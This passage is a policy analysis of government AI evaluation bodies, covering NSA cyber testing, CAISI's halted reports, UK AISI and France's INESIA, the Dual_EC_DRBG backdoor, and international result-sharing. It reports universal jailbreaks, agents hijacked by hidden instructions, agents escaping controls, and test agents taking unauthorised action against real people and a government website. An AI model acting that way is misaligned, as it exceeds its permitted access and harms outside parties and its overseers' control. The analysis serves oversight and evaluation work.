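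The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. It covers models' offensive cyber abilities, and officials were already discussing the next steps, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House did not disclose the standards or thresholds, or explain whether companies that declined would face consequences, according to The Yeshiva World's *White House Plans Voluntary Security Testing Of Advanced AI Models*. Lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

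Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*) and would not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). His statement is therefore weak evidence of what access the NSA had in August.

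The White House told developers that the testing programme would exclude models with openly published weights. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it after release. If testing before release is useful for closed models, it should be at least as useful for open ones, so the exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

Kosiba wanted access for the NSA's own work as well as for safety testing, and spoke of acquiring AI faster. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The 2024 memorandum had kept the institute out of purchasing decisions. The NSA now both evaluates models and buys them, so a developer that submits a model for evaluation is also showing it to a potential customer. That may make developers more willing to take part. It also gives them a reason to avoid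 offending the agency, and gives the agency a reason to welcome powerful hacking abilities that a safety evaluator would want to limit.

### Arguments over the NSA's role

The main argument for giving the NSA the lead is its expertise. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models' safeguards and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters complex, which houses some of the world's most advanced code-breaking. A former official told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from developers when they examined models, but that the government now felt able to test a model alone.

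There is also a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If foreign governments could read the tests, they might work out which attacks the United States can and cannot detect. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, acknowledges this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026).

These arguments are strongest for cyber-attacks and cryptography. They don't show that the NSA should judge whether a model helps someone grow a virus, and section 3 does not propose this. Even on cybersecurity, the claim that nobody else in government has the skill is doubtful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, although small, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

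The main objection, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that the same agency sets the threshold and judges which models meet it. The NSA might, for example, count any model that completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks as covered. A model that completes 29 and fails another only because the NSA's software crashes would escape designation, and nobody outside the agency could find the error. The agency could also set the threshold too low because it wanted to see more models, and developers could not tell that from ordinary caution.

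Combining the two roles saves time, which matters in a 30-day window, and the people who know which attacks are dangerous are well placed to set the threshold. A wrong designation should also do a developer fairly little harm, provided the scheme is voluntary in practice. VandeHei reported in December 2026, without naming sources, that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but judged the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. If the report is right, the NSA can delay a product without a published rule or any obvious route of appeal.

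Other events in 2026 weaken the claim that taking part is a free choice. In June, the government made Anthropic suspend access to some of its most capable models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned its clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most competitors join.

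Hickok criticizes the order's democratic oversight. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. For medicines and cars, by contrast, the government publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers who hand a model to an American spy agency might face objections from their own governments. Neither prediction has been tested much yet.

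OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power and in June publicly asked for it to have more money and responsibilities. The company may trust civilian evaluators more, or it may prefer an evaluator with little power to delay its products. Either explanation suggests that developers see a real difference between testing by CAISI and testing by a security agency.

The intelligence agencies' influence grew further in the autumn. They had sought a greater part in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, which cites the Washington Post. In October Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force coordinating federal AI policy. Its remit is wider than security, since it also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Associated Press, *Trump names national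 intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a secret security matter was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

A bill from the House Science Committee would provide for voluntary agreements with companies covering "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate". If CAISI ran both kinds, it would move towards the model of a civilian institute with cleared staff. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise, secure facilities and supercomputers, and its laboratories also do much open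 science. Moving CAISI there would probably harm its openness and recruitment less than moving it to the War Department.

### Britain and France

UK AISI has close links with security agencies but remains a civilian body. In 2023, the director of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of UK AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. In September 2025, according to Transformer, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director.

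These links have not stopped UK AISI from publishing or from hiring leading researchers. Transformer credits it with finding weaknesses that other agencies overlook. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because any problems it found through classified work might not appear in public documents. CAISI also had less than a third of UK AISI's staff and about a sixth of its funding, so placement is only one possible reason for the difference.

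The British arrangement has the same potential conflict as the American one, since GCHQ also breaks codes and collects intelligence. But UK AISI has its own cyber testers and does not need GCHQ's permission to reach a conclusion from unclassified work. If the National Cyber Security Centre said a model was harmless, UK AISI could run its own tests and disagree. UK AISI lost early access to new American models in September 2026, despite Britain's intelligence partnership with the United States.

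France placed its institute closer to the security apparatus. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, dates from January 2025. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. INESIA has no separate legal identity. It is a partnership between the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team of digital regulation experts.

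The French secretariat coordinates security policy and is not a spy agency. Its agency ANSSI defends computer systems, while France's foreign intelligence service is separate and sits under the defence ministry. A French evaluator that reports a software flaw to ANSSI is therefore dealing with an agency whose main job is to get the flaw fixed. The NSA and GCHQ combine defence with espionage, so an institute inside either would face a much sharper conflict between fixing flaws and using them to spy.

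INESIA's membership should also reduce the usual drawbacks of placing an institute within the security apparatus. Inria can still recruit foreign researchers and publish their work, and not every evaluator has to become a security official. But nobody has to leave their own organisation, and if four bodies each lend part of their time, the institute may be slow to respond when a developer offers access to a model for two weeks. France has connected an institute to its security apparatus without handing it to an intelligence service, but INESIA is too new for anyone to judge how well this works under pressure.

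### The random-number standard NIST took from the NSA

NIST has relied on the NSA's expertise before, and in one case doing so badly damaged NIST's reputation. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ*, takes one coordinate of that point, drops 16 bits and releases the rest as its random output. It then calculates *sP* and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

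Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one output, this person can find *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and using a little more output to check which is right. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which contains the generator's next secret. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on, including encryption keys. Anyone who does not know *d* would have to solve a mathematical problem far beyond the computers of the time, and could not tell whether someone else knew *d*.

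People noticed the danger early. In 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked where *Q* came from. A contractor working on the draft replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it more openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the back door could work. NIST kept the method in its standard and did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST withdrew the method in April 2014.

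The NSA has never admitted knowing *d*. In 2015 its director of research wrote that it was regrettable that the agency had not dropped support for the method after researchers found the possible back door. By then unknown hackers had exploited the method by breaking into the code of Juniper, a maker of network equipment, and replacing the *Q* in its firewalls with a point of their own, which let them decrypt traffic.

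NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 with the help of seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest. It recommended that NIST remain free to ask for the NSA's advice, but be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. To do this, NIST needed more cryptographers and closer, more open work with outside researchers. The committee also asked NIST to review its formal duty to consult the NSA and seek changes wherever the duty hindered independent standards.

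The case does not carry over completely to AI testing. Dual_EC_DRBG became part of other people's products, where a weakness could give the NSA access to their secrets. A classified benchmark adds nothing to a model, so the agency would gain less by corrupting it. The NSA's secret advice has also sometimes been good. In the 1970s it advised on DES, an earlier encryption standard, and outsiders suspected that some unexplained parts of the design hid a back door. Those parts turned out to protect against an attack that academic researchers published only around 1990. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key. Outsiders at the time could not reliably tell the helpful choices from the harmful one.

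The present arrangement is riskier in one respect, because outsiders cannot inspect the NSA's cyber benchmark. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG in full, so two researchers at a private company could find the possible back door. An error in the benchmark could last much longer than seven years. If CAISI is to assess the NSA's conclusions the way the 2014 committee wanted NIST to assess the NSA's advice, it will need staff who are cleared to see the benchmark and skilled enough to find mistakes in it. CAISI had about $15 million for all its work in 2026.

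## What an institute can publish and what it withholds

NIST was open about how Dual_EC_DRBG worked, but the public could not find out why the NSA had wanted it. An AI safety institute can also be open about one part of its work and secretive about another, so it helps to look separately at its results, test methods, agreements with companies, and the decisions based on those results.

### Four objects of transparency

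The results are a model's scores and the failures testers found. The test methods include the questions or tasks, the scoring rules and the settings in which the model ran. An agreement sets out what a developer will give the institute and what the institute promises in return. The decisions are the steps a company or government takes afterwards, such as releasing a model, delaying it or restricting its export.

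The public learned more about the test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than about the decision to release it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI reported that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's testers also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. It released the model although UK AISI had not been able to verify the final version, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

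The American government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 without making its evidence public. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, though CAISI's findings apparently had little influence. Without those findings or the government's reasons, outsiders can't judge whether the restrictions were proportionate.

In May, officials had CAISI take down the announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The removal concealed very little, because copies of the press release survived elsewhere and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives the company's own account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI. The announcement had never included the contracts, which would show whether a developer can review a report before publication or object to it.

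Institutes can also publish part of their methods and withhold the rest. UK AISI makes Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, freely available but keeps many of its test questions private. Other evaluators can then run comparable tests without seeing UK AISI's questions.

### Reasons for withholding

Officials and developers give four main reasons for secrecy. Each covers certain details for a certain time.

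| Reason | What it justifies hiding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Publication would help attackers | Working attack steps, the wording of jailbreaks, correct answers about weapons | Until the developer fixes the flaw; indefinitely for weapons knowledge |
| Publication would expose trade secrets | An unreleased model's abilities and launch date; technical details of how it works | Until release; longer for technical details |
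| Developers could train their models to pass | Questions and answers | Until the institute retires the test |
| Publication would reveal a state's own capabilities | Tests and thresholds based on secret techniques or intelligence | Until the secret loses its value, possibly many years |

If an institute published the wording of a jailbreak, anyone could use it the same day. Security researchers face the same problem with flaws in ordinary software. They commonly tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, because a manufacturer has less reason to fix a flaw quickly if it knows the flaw will stay secret. An institute could set a similar deadline for flaws in a model's safeguards. A deadline would not work for weapons knowledge, because no fix by a developer would make it safe to publish.

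A published score can also help attackers choose a model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on software. Z.ai had already published the model's weights, so an attacker could have discovered this in an afternoon, and withholding the result would mainly have kept it from defenders. The argument for delaying publication is stronger when a closed model has a flaw that its developer is still fixing.

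In that report, CAISI reasonably disclosed more about its private hacking test than about its private biology test. It described the kinds of request in the hacking test, such as sabotage and evading common defences. It disclosed little more about the biology test than that the questions are sensitive and that the test measures how willingly and fully a model answers, not whether the answer is right.

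**Trade secrets.** A developer has a good claim to secrecy about a model that competitors don't know exists, but loses most of that claim at launch. A bad score may still embarrass the company, but that doesn't make it a trade secret. According to Longterm Wiki, UK AISI's early published results protected developers by replacing the models' names with colours. Readers learned that every model tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but could not tell which of those models they were using.

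Developers that grant voluntary access can ask for anonymity, and an institute may agree because it fears losing access to the next model. UK AISI has named models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 in its reports. It lost early access in September 2026, but reportedly because of White House pressure, so there is little sign that naming models led developers to withdraw access.

Leaked test questions can lead an evaluator to badly overestimate a model's abilities. Suppose a model can answer 40 of a test's 100 questions without having seen them before. If 30 typical questions leak and the model memorizes their answers, it will get those 30 right and 40% of the other 70, for a score of 58. A developer can train a model on leaked questions by accident, since the training data includes huge collections of web pages that may contain them.

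CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are consistent with the model having learned the answers to a public test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GPT-5.5 therefore led by about 6 percentage points on the public test and 36 on the private one. This does not prove that GLM-5.2 had learned the answers, because the two tests measure different skills and strong models get similar scores on the easier one.

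NIST has also launched a programme that keeps its test data private, initially for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). An institute can still let outsiders check a private test for mistakes by publishing sample questions at the start and the whole test once a replacement is ready.

Protecting state capabilities can justify hiding the NSA's cyber benchmark, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the voluntary testing framework that the White House finished on 3 August 2026. The White House withheld the whole document, the testing metrics and the date on which companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The metrics might reveal something about American techniques, but a start date or an appeal procedure would not.

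Even a list of the models the NSA had designated would help a foreign government estimate the secret threshold, by comparing those models with others on public tests. The estimate would be rough, though, and the US government could publish the list a few months late. Meanwhile, Hickok points out that many cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure have no way to learn how the government judges the models they must defend against.

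### Reasons for publishing

Publication lets other people find errors. In spring 2026 CAISI reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and that the gap between the two countries' models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which showed a fairly steady gap. The two measures rely on different tests and either could be misleading, but because CAISI published its finding, readers could see the disagreement and ask about it.

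Outsiders can also check published reports against each other. In a July report from CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser. In another report later that month, the same model scored 24%. A change in settings may explain the difference, but outsiders would not have noticed it if CAISI had circulated the reports only within government.

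Users such as company security teams can also act on published results and the caveats that come with them. The later report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July, four days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. It warned that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. The model completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The report also explained that the simulation had no active defenders and that the model's overall cyber rating rested on a single test.

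A company choosing a model to read its email might care more about hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of the model by hiding instructions in a message. CAISI found in 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

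Finally, publication shows whether an institute is doing its job. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but had published only a handful. The others may have led to important fixes, but taxpayers and legislators have no way to tell, and an institute that cannot show what it achieved will find it harder to ask for money.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

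In June 2026, shortly after President Trump signed the executive order on classified cyber testing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, also reports that CAISI continued to test models internally. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

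That story, from 8 November, said CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is only partly right. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on the 17th, so publication stopped completely for about six weeks at most. The Kimi K3 report followed within days. By 24 November, NIST's list of updates also included an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched in August. NIST judged GLM-5.3 the best openly available model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American models (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

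CAISI has also resumed publishing on methods. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On 24 November it asked for public comments by 22 February on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what someone could already do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

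CAISI has not resumed publishing reports devoted to American models. All three assessments since June concern Chinese models. The 2025 AI Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, which may explain why those resumed first. American models appear in the reports as comparisons. For example, the appendix on GLM-5.2 includes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with some of its safeguards switched off.

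The four reasons for secrecy do not explain this pattern well. A detailed account of an unreleased American model could expose trade secrets, but a report on one already on sale would raise much the same security concerns as the reports on Chinese models. Those concerns may even be smaller, because an American developer can still repair a closed model, while Z.ai cannot recall published weights. Even accurate measurements give readers a one-sided picture if CAISI describes weaknesses at length only when the developer is Chinese. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also made the reports look less neutral when he presented CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates".

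### What UK AISI disclosed

UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos on 13 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced the model. The institute reported continued improvement on exercises in which a model searches for a hidden flag, and a larger advance on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average.

The post dealt only with cybersecurity. It did not give the steps of the model's attacks, publish the terms on which Anthropic had granted access, or recommend whether Anthropic should release the model. The attack steps could help criminals, so withholding them is easy to defend. It is harder to justify withholding the terms of access, which would show readers how free the institute was to criticise. CEPA summarised the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical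 infrastructure, but a test on a simulated office network without defenders cannot establish that. Readers can correct the exaggeration because UK AISI published its caveats.

UK AISI can publish this quickly partly because it prepares before a model arrives. It says it writes down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions, and drafts the report, before testing starts. This practice, called preregistration, also protects against selective reporting. If the plan lists eight tests and the report covers six, a reviewer who has seen the plan can ask about the other two.

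During a routine UK AISI cyber evaluation in late July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute disclosed this about a week later and identified the models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). It also said it had changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In October it published a longer investigation into why the models had behaved that way.

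The disclosure reflected badly on UK AISI as well as on the developers, because the institute had been responsible for containing the agents. It is good evidence that UK AISI will publish something embarrassing, but weaker evidence that it does so routinely. The people affected might have revealed the incident anyway, and outsiders cannot know about any incident the institute kept to itself.

### Freedom-of-information law

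People can request information that an institute has not published. The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency such as NIST. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives a similar right to request information from public authorities, and it covers UK AISI because it is part of a government department. Both laws set a basic deadline of 20 working days, which agencies often miss, and both contain exemptions.

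| Material | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests and results | Exempt if properly classified; other statutes also protect NSA activities and nuclear data | Always exempt if it comes from or relates to a listed security body, such as GCHQ; otherwise exempt if national security requires it and the public interest favours secrecy |
| Secrets that a developer supplied | Exempt if the developer keeps them private and supplied them in confidence | Exempt if a court would treat disclosure as a breach of confidence |
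| The institute's own unclassified test questions | No exemption clearly fits | May be exempt on grounds such as national security or unfinished research, if the public interest favours secrecy |
| Internal advice about a decision | Usually exempt for 25 years | Exempt if the public interest favours secrecy |

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps showing the danger from stored explosives, even though the maps might help an attacker. CAISI could have the same difficulty withholding its private biology questions. It can protect some material through cooperative research agreements, such as the one it has with OpenMined, because American law lets agencies withhold certain commercially valuable findings from such work for up to five years. Classifying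 the questions is the surest protection, so a law meant to increase openness may encourage an institute to make more of its work secret.

In Britain, an institute's relationship with security agencies matters more, because a report that UK AISI writes with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre may fall entirely outside the right of access under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials would then not have to argue that withholding the report served the public. If UK AISI ran the same test alone, they normally would have to, and the Information Commissioner could overrule them. Parliament can also exempt a body from the Act, as it did with the research agency ARIA in 2022.

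Both countries protect secrets that a developer hands over, but that protection does not as clearly cover a score the institute worked out itself. Officials may argue that the score reveals something confidential about the model, but that argument gets weaker once the model is on sale and anyone can test it. A request for CAISI's unclassified findings on released American models would therefore have a better chance than a request for the NSA's benchmark, which Hickok rightly considers out of reach.

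Requests are least useful for understanding decisions. White House staff whose only job is to advise the president fall outside the American act. A requester might obtain CAISI's copy of an instruction to stop publishing, but probably not the discussion that led to it. In both countries a dispute over a request can also take years, and the model it concerns may be obsolete by then.

### Publishing in part

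An institute can publish a summary and put the sensitive details in a classified annex. The summary might report that a model gave useful help with three of five stages in making a weapon, and the annex would identify the stages. This suits classified tests, where the alternative is usually to publish nothing. But whoever writes the summary can make it too reassuring, and most readers cannot check it against the annex.

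Delayed release works better for trade secrets and repairable flaws. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of the institute's test results to show how quickly capabilities are growing without revealing any developer's plans. Delayed release helps users less, because they need to know about a model while they are still using it. A delay should end automatically on a fixed date unless an official explains why it must continue. CAISI's halt had no announced end date, so outsiders could not tell when it was overdue.

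A third possibility is to publish the full report with visible gaps and a reason for each one. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, marks its redactions with asterisks. An institute could go further and label each gap with a reason from a closed list, such as the four reasons above. Officials could still misuse these reasons, but they would have to do so openly. If they called an unflattering score for a released model a trade secret, for instance, readers could see how weak that claim was.

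Reviewers with security clearances can examine what an institute withholds. In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees and auditors from the Government Accountability Office already examine classified programmes. They could compare an annex with its public summary, or check that the NSA applies its threshold consistently. They would need technical help to judge a benchmark, and secrecy rules might stop them from explaining what they found. Britain has an additional problem, because the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the agencies while an ordinary Commons committee examines UK AISI. Both committees could miss classified work that the agencies and UK AISI do together.

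The Federation of American Scientists wants independent assessors to review the classified benchmark. It also wants NIST to consult the security agencies and publish criteria for the process that gives trusted partners early access to models.

The White House could divide its August framework the same way, immediately publishing the start date, companies' rights and the criteria for partners, and keeping the benchmark and threshold in an unpublished annex. Auditors with security clearances would still have to read the annex, because nobody else could tell whether officials had used it to hide something merely embarrassing.

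## Sharing information between national institutes

An institute that keeps a result from the public can still pass it to another government's institute. That government may need the result more, because it may be defending hospitals and power stations against a model its own institute has had no chance to test.

### Why institutes want each other's information

Most leading developers are American, so an institute elsewhere can test an unreleased model only if a foreign company agrees. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Other institutes had to rely on what UK AISI told them or published. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*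 that sharing results would keep all institutes informed about models that only some of them can test.

Sharing also saves money and spares developers repeated tests. Britain has put £360 million into UK AISI, which few governments could match.

A model can do damage far from the country that tested it. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that a model from OpenAI, a US company, had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

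### What stops them sharing

Under originator control, whoever supplies a secret decides who else may see it. Suppose the NSA discovers that a model can break into a certain power-station controller and lets CAISI tell UK AISI. If UK AISI then learns that Canadian power stations use the same controller, it can't warn Canada until the NSA agrees. A British report that repeats the finding carries the same restriction. The rule can keep an institute from acting on a danger it has noticed, but governments would share far fewer secrets without it, because a supplier can't judge the security of every country its partner might tell.

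English judges tested the rule in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about his treatment. The Foreign Secretary had argued that publication would make the United States share less intelligence, but the court ruled against him, largely because an American court had already revealed the substance of the paragraphs. In 2013 Parliament restricted judges' power to order such disclosures.

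Contracts impose a similar restriction on company secrets. An institute usually needs the developer's consent before it gives a foreign partner anything it learned under a testing agreement. Adan and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to sign such agreements if the results will be shared abroad. When Scale AI announced a partnership with the American institute, it said developers could test a model once and share the results with other institutes "if desired", so a developer may choose not to share a bad result.

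Differences in vetting are another obstacle. Someone with a British security clearance can read a classified American document only if the two governments have agreed to recognise each other's vetting and the document is marked for release to Britain.

Even close allies are rivals. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of institutes. The June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States, according to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after 18 days. According to the letter, officials did not disclose their security concern at first, and it later turned out to be a narrow finding about a jailbreak.

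The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to keep new models from UK AISI. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. On that account, Washington wanted only to delay Britain's access. Even a delay matters, because a government that learns of a dangerous ability first can repair its networks while its allies' are still exposed.

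### Thurnherr's framework

The most systematic attempt to decide what institutes should share comes from Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. The paper advises the British and American institutes on what to give the rest of the network. It starts by asking whether sharing a piece of information would do any good, mainly by building trust between institutes, helping them agree on risks and standards, or increasing their capacity. If so, the institute asks two more questions:

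1. Is the information proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is yes, it should keep the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute should decide according to its own country's priorities.

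| Thurnherr's category | What to do | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Judge case by case | Early research; detailed test methods; risk estimates and forecasts; results of tests after release; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out |
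| "High trust" | Keep from the network | Results of pre-release tests before the model is out; access to unreleased models; weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

Detailed test methods fall in the middle category because evaluators often have to use special techniques to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use the same techniques. Forecasts can also be risky to share, because a thief who learned that a future model would probably be good at a certain kind of attack would have more reason to steal it.

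A result can move between categories. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased model completes 15 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and 24 once testers give it special tools and instructions.

Sharing the test result before release would reveal what a company's secret product can do. UK AISI should therefore keep the result from the international network of institutes, but could share it with CAISI if the developer agreed.

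After release, anyone can test the model, so the score is no longer much of a secret. The special tools and instructions might still help an attacker, so the answer to the second question is unclear. UK AISI might send the score to every member and the tools only to institutes that can protect them.

A short summary, also written after release, might report only that the model is much better than its predecessor at attacking weakly defended networks. The answer to both questions is now no, so UK AISI can share the summary. Thurnherr puts test results as a group in the middle category, but notes that the level of detail matters and that later work should divide the categories more finely.

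Shortening the result does much less to make it shareable before the model's release. Nine other governments would learn from even one sentence that a company had a powerful model on the way, and leaving out the company's name would not help much when so few companies could have built it. Yet a warning is most useful to defenders before attackers can get the model. The framework gives too little weight to such early warnings. Trust, agreement and capacity are all long-term benefits, and an urgent warning about one model fits none of them well, although the paper does allow for information that is "otherwise beneficial".

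The framework also treats the institute as free to decide whether to share information. In practice, an institute may need permission from a developer or a security agency, however it answers the framework's two questions. Adding a third question about whose consent the institute needs would make the framework more realistic.

Thurnherr reasons from general categories and does not measure outcomes. The paper gives no example of a member leaking a result, or of a developer ceasing to cooperate because an institute had shared one. The ratings are therefore informed judgements, and an institute could reasonably disagree with them.

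Thurnherr acknowledges that some of the premises may not last. If a law let an institute compel developers to give access, the institute would have less need to keep them happy. The argument for protecting their secrets from other institutes would then be somewhat weaker, though leaks would still be a danger. The paper also assumes that Britain and the United States both have information that other members lack, but in September 2026 Britain was itself waiting for the US government's permission.

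### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

The US and UK governments signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. They promised to align their scientific approaches, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges, according to FedScoop's *Department of Commerce announces US, UK AI safety partnership*.

US AISI and UK AISI soon tested an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release in October 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, their joint account published four weeks after the release, describes "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safeguards.

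Because the institutes ran separate tests, each could keep its own information secret. UK AISI used 47 cyber challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, while the American institute used 40 public ones. The American institute published its biology findings, but UK AISI withheld its own.

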